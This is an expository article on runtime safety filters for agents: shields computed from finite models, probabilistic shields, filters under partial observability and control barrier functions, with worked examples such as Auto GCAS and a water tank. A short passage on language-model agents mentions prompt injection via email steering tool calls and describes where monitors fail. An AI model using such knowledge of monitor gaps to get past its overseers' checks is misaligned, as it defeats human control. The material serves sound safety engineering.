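# Runtime action filters for AI agents and their dependence on a correct world model

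## What a runtime action filter does and what it must know

A runtime action filter checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. The agent may be a human pilot, a learned driving program, or a language model that edits files and sends messages. Engineers add a filter when they cannot prove that the agent will always act safely, as is usually the case with systems trained on data. They can then concentrate their proofs on the filter, which is generally much simpler than the agent. The filter's guarantees depend on its world model, which comprises all its assumptions about the current state of the world, what each action will do, and what its own labels and names refer to.

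F-16 fighters have carried one such filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

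The filter performed the rescue by running a loop that it repeats for as long as it is switched on. It first takes an observation of the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system. It then receives a proposal, which is the command from the pilot's controls. For its check, the filter projects the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. The filter lets the pilot's command through unchanged as long as the path clears the ground. Otherwise, it executes a fallback action, here the roll and a pull-up at five g, and returns control when the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain. An override is any intervention that blocks or replaces a proposal.

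Much of the research on filters concerns agents that learn, and it uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The usual mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

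An agent that learns this way may find out that an action is disastrous by taking it, which is a good reason to use a filter during training as well as afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) defines the filter as a function φ. The agent proposes action a in state s, and the environment receives φ(s, a). The filter is then part of the environment from the agent's perspective, and the agent faces a modified MDP in which no action it proposes has an unsafe effect.

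### Why the filter must look ahead

A filter that only compared the next state with a list of forbidden states would often act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while its state does not yet count as a failure. Hobbs and colleagues do the calculation for a car approaching a wall. A car moving at speed v that can brake at a rate of at most b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it can avoid the wall exactly when its distance d from the wall satisfies d ≥ v²/2b. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet crashed, but it would need more than 300 feet to stop even if it braked at one g.

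The states that meet this condition make up the safe set, from which, according to the model, the agent can still avoid failure forever. Observation alone cannot locate the edge of this set, because a perfect camera would show d and v, but b is a prediction about what braking will do. If a wet road halves b, the necessary distance doubles.

Given the safe set, the filter needs to look only one step ahead. It allows an action if every next state possible under the model is in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. Such an action always exists, because a state belongs to the safe set only if some action keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

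*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, calls such a filter "perfect" when it uses the largest possible safe set, since it then overrides only actions that would leave that set. Nobody can compute this set for most robots of practical interest, because the standard numerical method needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and it becomes impractical at about six. Practical filters therefore use smaller safe sets, which are easier to find but can prevent the robot from doing its task. For example, a robot in a static room can avoid all collisions by never moving, but then it can't do anything useful. The review also describes prototype self-driving cars that failed to secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

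### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Filters look very different across fields, but Hsu and colleagues show that a broad class of them has the same three parts: a monitor that assesses the proposed action, a fallback, and an intervention rule that determines what to execute when the monitor rejects the proposal. The fallback is a complete policy, not just a single action. In Auto GCAS, the intervention rule switches control from the pilot to the recovery manoeuvre. Filters built on control barrier functions instead choose the control closest to the proposal among those that pass, so an override may be only a slight steering correction.

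Their central theorem rests on two conditions. First, the monitor may pass an action only if the system is not failing now and the fallback could keep it safe from every state the action might lead to. Second, whenever the fallback's own action would pass the monitor, the intervention rule must execute an action that also passes, no matter what the agent proposed. If both conditions hold and the fallback's action passes at the start, the system never fails, whichever agent is in charge. As with the car, every executed action leaves the fallback able to keep the system safe, so it remains available at the next step, even if it never runs.

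One of their examples is a robot moving through a building without a map. Its filter allows an action only if the robot could still stop afterward within the space its sensors have already confirmed is free. Otherwise, the filter brakes. It needs no information about the rooms ahead or the robot's goal, but it needs the robot's exact position, a correct model of how the robot moves and brakes, and sensors that never mark an occupied spot as free. It also assumes that nothing else in the building moves.

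### Where the idea comes from

Engineers and computer scientists developed this arrangement in several fields. In avionics, the Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the rule that the system should reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can stabilise. In computer security, Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before a violation. Control theorists developed barrier functions, which limit how fast a machine may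 approach the edge of its safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning with shields, filters that an algorithm computes from a specification and a finite model of the environment.

The newest branch deals with language-model agents that make tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, edit a file or send a message. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the theory of security monitors directly to these agents, and the theory fits them closely. Schneider's first example is a monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", that forbids sending any message after a file has been read. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent into this kind of sequence, in which each call looks ordinary but the whole is harmful. Most defences now in use are rules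 that examine calls one at a time. *Tether* (2026) goes further and seeks machine-checked proofs that its rule set keeps secret data from reaching the agent. Other proposals would filter plain conversation. In a hypothetical case from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the filter changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

### What the filter must have right

Each of these designs works only if the filter correctly represents the current state, the effects of actions, the specification and its own fallback.

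A filter with a sound rule can still be dangerous if it is wrong about the current state. A failure of the inertial navigation system could have led Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made sure it does not activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Most of the theory assumes that the filter observes the state perfectly. Where that is unrealistic, a filter can track every state consistent with its observations and allow only actions that are safe in all of them, though it will then override more often. For software, Schneider requires that the monitor's input be a correct and complete record of what the program does, and that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor.

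An action's effects depend on everything that happens between the command and its consequences, including tyre grip, wind, motor wear and what other drivers do next. Filters that simulate a recovery before each decision, as Auto GCAS does, can adapt to new circumstances more easily than filters that use a precomputed safe set. But a simulated path tends to become less accurate the further it runs, so the filter's decision is less reliable when the fallback takes a long time to reach safety.

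The specification formally states what must never happen, and it has to match what its writers meant. Schneider's monitor enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including those hidden deep inside it. Rule sets of realistic size are likely to miss some cases. The one *Tether* uses in its experiments has 24 rules, plus numerous lists of permitted items and exempted file paths. Language models are not yet dependable at writing specifications either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

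Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in a run. For example, once a seller has taken a customer's money, the monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because there is no particular moment at which a seller who does nothing breaks the rule. A filter of this type can therefore keep an agent from doing harm but cannot ensure that the agent finishes its task.

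Finally, the filter needs a fallback action, and stopping is not always safe or possible. A delivery robot can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback may have to be a circle that it can fly indefinitely without hitting anything. If a rule limits how long anyone may wait for a resource, halting the program doesn't help because the wait continues. Even a well-chosen fallback is wrong at certain moments. Auto GCAS must not begin a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, and its designers ranked their requirements accordingly: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. That order reflects what pilots would tolerate. One pilot remarked during development that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

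### The form of every guarantee

Proofs about filters generally show that the agent never violates the specification if the world behaves as modeled. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, x_k is the state at step k, the failure set F contains the forbidden states, and D contains every disturbance the designers allow for, such as gusts of wind or errors in the equations of motion. The filter guarantees that x_k stays outside F at every step for every sequence of disturbances drawn from D. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside D. A weaker, probabilistic version replaces D with a probability distribution and guarantees only that the agent avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, so failure can occur even when every assumption holds.

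The condition that the model is correct is part of the mathematics behind a filter's guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game between the agent's side and the environment, and they count the game as won for the agent's side when the environment makes a move that the model rules out. They chose this rule because a shield has to work only where its model holds. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent stays safe throughout training, whatever policies it tries, if a perfect filter exists, training starts inside the safe set and the environment's probabilities do not change over time. These conditions concern the filter and the world, not the agent's policy, which makes filters attractive for agents that nobody understands well.

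Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions under which such a guarantee applies the operational design domain, which may be limited to certain roads, weather and hours of the day. Hsu and colleagues treat the choice of D as the same kind of decision. A designer could make the condition impossible to violate by assuming that any action may lead to any state. That model is never wrong, but it leaves no safe set, since the next step might always be a failure. A filter is useful only if its model excludes some outcomes, and its guarantee lapses if one of them happens.

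## Shields computed from a finite model of the environment

A shield's world model is easier to inspect than any other filter's, because engineers write out the whole model in advance as a finite set of states and transitions. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank to explain how an algorithm turns such a model into a shield.

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while its inlet valve is open, and none while it is shut. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case. The cost of heating the water depends on the level in an unknown way, so a learning agent operates the valve and tries to find the cheapest way to run the tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each setting for at least three seconds.

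### From a specification to a game

The engineer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). The limits on the level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for shutting the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

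The formula requires that whenever the valve is open now and shut at the next step, it stays shut for the two steps after that. A matching formula applies the same rule to opening.

Standard algorithms translate such formulas into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one observation and one action at each step and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs. The tank's automaton has to track the valve setting and how recently it changed. It only needs to track whether the water level is below 1, between 1 and 99, or above 99.

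A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the tank can behave. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 litres a second (1 in, 1 out) and 2 (2 in, none out). With the valve shut, it falls by between 0 and 1. The abstraction leaves out the heater, the energy bill and the likelihood of each flow rate. It has to accept every sequence of events that the real tank can produce, but it may also accept sequences that never happen, so it can be quite coarse. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The algorithm computed that shield in two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed.

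The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game between the agent's side and the environment. Each game state pairs one state from each automaton. At each turn, the environment picks an observation and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side loses if the game ever reaches the specification's error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

### Solving the game for the water tank

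Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game backwards. The algorithm keeps a list of dangerous states, which at first contains only the error states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set for this model. The shield allows an action if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next.

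The tank's limits, in whole litres, follow from the worst case, in which 2 litres flow in every second the valve is open and none flow out. The level must stay below 100. The highest safe level is therefore 97 if the valve has to stay open for one more second, and 95 if it has to stay open for two. Opening a shut valve commits the agent to three seconds, which can add up to 6 litres. The level can then rise from 93 to 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it can reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

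The lower limit works the same way. Once the agent shuts the valve, it must keep it shut for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain. The tank must therefore hold at least 4 litres when the valve shuts to ensure that 1 litre remains.

Opening the valve at 94 would often be safe, because someone would probably draw some water during those three seconds. The shield blocks the action anyway because the abstraction includes the worst case. The threshold of 93 also depends on the assumption that inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second.

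### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of currently safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, or post-posed shield, receives the agent's proposed action and executes it if it is safe; otherwise, it executes a safe action instead. If the tank stands at 95 with the valve shut, a pre-shield offers only "keep it shut", while a post-shield lets the agent propose "open" but keeps the valve shut.

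Pre-shields and post-shields use the same winning region but require different things of the agent. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do this. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

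A post-shield may replace an unsafe action with one that is safe but useless for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. They tried this with a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best route. Replacing an action also means that the reward may not reflect what the agent proposed, so the designer has to decide which action to credit during training.

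### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and that they interfere as little as possible.

A shield is correct if the specification holds throughout every run and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Both conditions hold because the game starts in the winning region, where, as in any safe set, there is always an action that keeps the game inside. The specification can fail only after the environment does something that the abstraction rules out.

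The proof of minimal interference takes an action that the shield has blocked and shows that the shield had to block it. It constructs an alternative environment that is consistent with everything that has happened so far and gives positive probability to everything the abstraction permits. Because the blocked action leads out of the winning region, the environment can then force a violation within finitely many steps, whatever the agent does. The moves that force it have positive probability in the alternative environment. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction. The action might still have been safe in the actual tank. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, so its shield blocks more actions.

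For rules of the form "never leave this set of states", there is exactly one most permissive safe controller, which allows every action that any other safe controller allows. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use this fact for robots that discover obstacles as they move. They compute one shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot detects several obstacles, the method keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The method removes such states, then any states that have lost their last action, and so on. In their tests, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

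### When the environment contradicts the model

Suppose the tank's level rises by 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction does not allow. Any run that violates the abstraction counts as a win for the agent's side, so the algorithm merges all such cases into a single "paradise state" from which that side cannot lose.

Some rule of this kind is necessary. If contradictions counted as losses, the environment could win from any state by making an impossible move, so the winning region would be empty and no shield would exist.

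Under this rule, every action taken in the paradise state counts as winning, so the shield allows all of them. A tank shield built exactly this way therefore stops filtering when the evidence shows that its model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that reaching this state proves the abstraction incorrect, which makes it a natural trigger for an alarm or an emergency fallback. Their construction includes neither, so an engineer would have to add one.

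### Shields that accept some risk

The game does not include probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone flying among buildings in a south-west wind. A cell beside a building is dangerous if a gust could push the drone into the wall however the drone steers. Cells two and three moves away are also dangerous, because the wind could push the drone the same way on every move. The shield keeps the drone out of all these cells, however rare such a run of gusts may be. In some environments every action carries some risk, so no shield of this kind exists.

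Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the game with a Markov decision process. For each action, they compute the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking it. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. A weakness of this rule is that when the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above 0, because δ times a positive risk is always greater than zero.

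A more recent version appears in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about learning the probabilities from data during training. This version looks a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon h. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a horizon is useful because, over unlimited time, an accident with even a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen. A designer might set h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

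Let P_h(s, a) be the best achievable probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. If T(s, a, s′) is the model's probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, then

P_h(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. V_{h−1}(s′) is 0 if s′ is unsafe, and otherwise it is the highest value of P_{h−1}(s′, b) over all actions b. With no steps left, V is 1 for every safe state. The shield has two cases:

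- It allows every action with P_h(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ, if there are any.
- If there are none, it allows every action with P_h(s, a) ≥ max_b P_h(s, b) − κ.

The parameter θ is the tolerated risk, and κ sets how close to the safest action the agent must stay when no action meets that tolerance. Suppose θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.02. In a state where three actions have safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.80, the shield allows the first two. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.70, no action reaches the required 0.95, so the shield allows those within 0.02 of the safest, which are again the first two. The agent then faces a risk of at least 10%, twice the stated tolerance.

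### Why the risk of a whole episode can be much larger

These probabilistic shields are memoryless: they depend only on the current state and do not account for risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes four decisions and the probability of failure over all four should be at most 0.1. At each decision, action A is safe and action B causes failure with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at the first decision because the agent could choose A from then on and keep the total at 0.1. It allows B at the other three decisions for the same reason, so an agent that always picks B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

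The gap between the per-action threshold θ and the total risk of failure widens with the number of decisions. If an agent takes an independent 1% risk 100 times, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though every action satisfied θ = 0.01. The threshold limits future risk only if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, which an agent trained to maximise reward may not do.

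Adding a memory helps, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that in general no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with any acceptable policy. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state fails half the time, which is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent reaches the first state and proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot distinguish between these policies, because they differ only in what the agent would have done in the other state. Blocking the action could interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both states would let the total risk exceed the limit.

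A shield that bounds total risk must therefore either fix in advance where the agent may take risks or let the agent choose. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) let the agent choose in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They attach to each state a limit on the risk the agent may still run. With every action, the agent also sets a new limit for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of the new limits may not exceed the current limit, and no state's limit may be lower than its minimum achievable risk.

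In the four-decision example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.1. If it picks B, the failed state, whose risk is 1, uses up 0.1 × 1, the whole allowance, so on the successful branch the agent must choose A from then on. If it picks A first, it keeps the 0.1 for later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the initial allowance during and after training if the model's safety-related probabilities are correct.

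*RECREG* (2026) tracks risk more simply, by giving each step t a risk budget ε_t. It allows the agent's action only if a known safe policy could take over afterwards with a failure probability below ε_t. If the budgets add up to at most ε, as with ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, the risk of failure over the whole run is also at most ε. In a run without a fixed end, the budgets have to shrink towards zero, so the agent gets less and less freedom.

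Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add choices from a record of what the agent has tried to do, one by one, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. If they update the shield while the agent is running, they have to wait until an episode ends before allowing a new choice. Otherwise the shield in the two-state example would approve the fatal action in whichever state the agent reached, and the total risk would be 1.

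The method was tested on a power-management task, in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, with a risk limit of 1%. With a memoryless shield that used a fixed risk margin, a greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time, exactly as often as with no shield. The method's own shield kept failures to 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield that tolerates no risk. The difference was much larger in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where the zero-risk shield allowed a greedy agent only 2% of its choices. With a risk limit of 20%, a shield built from records allowed 97%, and the agent fell into the pit 12.5% of the time.

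### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The shields described so far receive the correct current state. When a shield receives only partial observations, the usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds the probability of each observation in each state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields that use the belief support, which is the set of states the system could be in, and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

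In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the updated set contains every state that the action could reach from some state in the old set and that could have produced the new observation. The designer therefore needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities.

Carr and colleagues also prove which mistakes in the list of transitions are harmless. If the specification covers only what to avoid, the list must include every real transition but may also include ones that never occur. If the shield also has to keep a goal within reach, the list must be exactly right, because an imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a way to the goal.

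The weakness of this approach is that it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a near certainty. If a camera occasionally confuses any place with any other, almost the whole map may stay in the set, and perhaps no action is safe everywhere in it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses this by keeping upper and lower bounds on the probability of each state, based on estimates of how often the perception system errs. The shield can then discount unlikely states, but its guarantee also depends on the estimated error rates.

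### Size limits and current tools

Designers keep the number of states manageable by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots. They left out the rewards still to be collected, since these don't affect collisions, which shrank their models by at least ten orders of magnitude. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

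Another way to save computation is to compute the shield while the agent is running. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a service robot that has to choose a direction only at the end of a corridor. While the robot drives along the corridor, the program calculates the risk of each choice in the situations that could arise by the time the robot reaches the end. They applied the method to a two-player version of the computer game Snake. However, each calculation covers only a limited number of steps ahead.

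Until recently, using a shield also required much specialised programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that automates much of this work. The user supplies a safety property, a risk threshold, and a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. It then attaches a pre-shield or a post-shield to any training environment that uses Gymnasium, the standard programming interface. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. The library can also treat other agents as adversaries and compute a guarantee that covers their worst possible behaviour.

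In one demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% fell into the lava only a few times during training and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training.

The environments in demonstrations like this one come from MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer built. The software generates the PRISM model from the same definition as the environment, so the two always match. For any other environment, someone has to write the model by hand and keep it small, because the library still lists every state individually. They also have to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, rounding continuous measurements where necessary. The library cannot check whether this function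 returns the true state. If it returns a water level of 92 when the actual level is 95, the shield will allow the valve to open because that is safe at 92, even if it is unsafe at 95.

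## Control barrier functions and other filters for continuous motion

A shield lists every state in its model, but a moving machine can have any position and speed, so it has infinitely many states. Rounding them to a grid is practical only when there are few variables. A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the list with a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall.

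Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory for machines whose motion follows the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The state x usually contains positions and speeds, and the dot denotes a rate of change. The control u is what the agent proposes, such as a motor force. The term f(x) describes what the machine does without control, such as coasting or falling, and g(x) describes how strongly each control acts in that state. Engineers call such a system control-affine.

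The rate of change of h is then

ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u,

where the gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each state variable. The filter can therefore calculate how quickly any proposal would use up the remaining margin.

### The condition on h and the quadratic program

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge. His theorem does not restrict motion in the interior, so a filter that used it alone would act only at the edge. Some early work on barrier functions instead did not let h fall anywhere. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls this too restrictive inside the safe set. Under that rule, a robot could never move closer to a wall, however far away it was.

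The CBF condition is a compromise:

ḣ ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number. (In the general theory, any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can take the place of α·h.) Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. The proof also requires that ∇h is not zero on the edge and that the executed control does not jump as the state changes.

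The condition also helps if noise or a small modelling error pushes the machine out of the safe set. Outside the set h is negative, so the condition forces it to rise, and the filter steers the machine back. Ames and colleagues also report a converse result for bounded safe sets, that if any controller can keep the machine inside, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of the increasing function. In principle, the condition therefore does not rule out any bounded safe set that a controller could keep the machine inside.

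To choose the control, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If u_p is the agent's proposal, the filter finds the u that minimises

‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α·h(x).

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a sum of squares subject to a constraint that is linear in u. With one constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a short formula. The filter passes the proposal unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise shifts it by the smallest amount that makes the two sides of the condition equal.

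### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot directly controls its speed u towards a wall. If h is its distance from the wall, then ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ α·h. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away.

If the agent proposes 1.5 metres per second at the start, the filter slows the robot to 1. If it proposes 0.6, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall. If the agent always proposes to go too fast, the robot's distance from the wall follows h = 2e^(−0.5t). The robot is 0.4 metres away after about 3.2 seconds and just over a centimetre away after 10, but it never touches the wall. If the robot can also move sideways, the filter reduces only the part of its motion that points at the wall.

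A larger α gives the agent more freedom. With α = 2, the robot could approach at 4 metres per second from the same starting point, but it would have to slow down much more sharply. Either way, the guarantee assumes that the measured distance is right and that the robot moves at exactly the speed commanded.

Computers issue controls at intervals, so practical filters often use a discrete-time form of the condition:

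h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(state),

with γ between 0 and 1. If the robot receives ten commands a second, γ = 0.05 lets it cover 0.1 metres in the first step, which is again 1 metre per second. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe the two extremes. With γ = 1, the filter checks only that the next state is in the safe set, as a shield does, so the machine may rush to the edge and stop abruptly. With γ close to 0, the margin can hardly shrink, and the filter intervenes early and gently. They ran their filter on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the filter never took longer than about 28.

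### Why a valid h is hard to find

Distance works as h in the wall example only because the robot can change its speed instantly. Most machines control a force, which changes their acceleration. When such a robot moves towards the wall at speed v, ḣ = −v. This expression does not contain the control, so the filter cannot correct ḣ at that moment.

Ames and colleagues solve this by adding a second function, h₂ = ḣ + α·h. In the example, h₂ = 0.5d − v, where d is the distance to the wall. It is non-negative as long as the robot's speed is within the old cap. The filter now applies the same kind of condition to h₂, whose rate of change does contain the acceleration a. With 0.5 for both rates, the result is a ≤ 0.25d − v. At 2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the robot must brake at 0.3 metres per second squared or more. If the robot starts within the speed cap, it stays within the cap and never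 hits the wall.

The same technique made a simulated two-legged robot step from one stepping stone to the next. Two functions kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it could land only on the stone.

Actuator limits cause a different problem. A car 40 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second is exactly at the speed cap for α = 0.5. The formula above requires it to brake at 10 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage only 5, the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking from this moment would stop the car in exactly 40 metres.

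A better choice of h for this car is d − v²/(2b), where b is the strongest available braking. This is the stopping-distance rule from the introduction, written as a function. Under full braking h stays constant, so some permitted control always satisfies the condition.

Few machines have such a convenient formula for h. Ames and colleagues describe a general method that starts from a known evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or hard braking. For each state, h is the smallest margin the machine would have during the manoeuvre if it started from that state. The quadratic program also requires the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. If the equations of motion are polynomials, software can search for a polynomial h directly, and researchers have found functions for lane keeping and cruise control this way.

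Wabersich and colleagues have a simpler construction for linear systems with convex constraints. They start with any convex set that some control can always keep the machine inside. For each state x, they find the factor that scales the set so that its edge passes through x, and subtract that factor from 1. The result is always a valid h for that set, equal to 1 at the centre and 0 on the edge.

Even with a valid h, a filter may not use all of the machine's controls. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, worked with a tracked robot. Driving changes the robot's distance to an obstacle immediately, whereas turning changes only the direction of its later motion. With a standard h based on position, turning does nothing to satisfy the condition, so the filter can slow the robot but cannot steer it around the obstacle. They built an h that also depends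 on the robot's heading, so that both driving and turning can help satisfy the condition.

Constraints can also conflict. For example, there may be no acceleration that keeps a car far enough from both the vehicle ahead and the one behind. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) gives conditions under which a filter can keep a system in several safe sets at once. Daş and colleagues instead merged all the obstacles around their robot into one function. They solved Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at the obstacles' edges.

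When safety conflicts with the machine's task, designers usually relax the task. In the cruise control of Ames and colleagues, the program may miss the chosen speed, with a penalty for doing so, but the following distance is a strict limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *When are safety filters safe?* that once the program gives up the stabilising condition to preserve safety, the machine's other variables may not stay within bounds.

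### Machines that stay safe but get stuck or run away

Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, and its agent always proposes moving straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the pillar, the proposal points directly into it, and the permitted control closest to that proposal is to stand still. The proposal doesn't change, so the robot stays there. A robot that arrives slightly off-centre keeps the sideways part of its motion and slides around the pillar.

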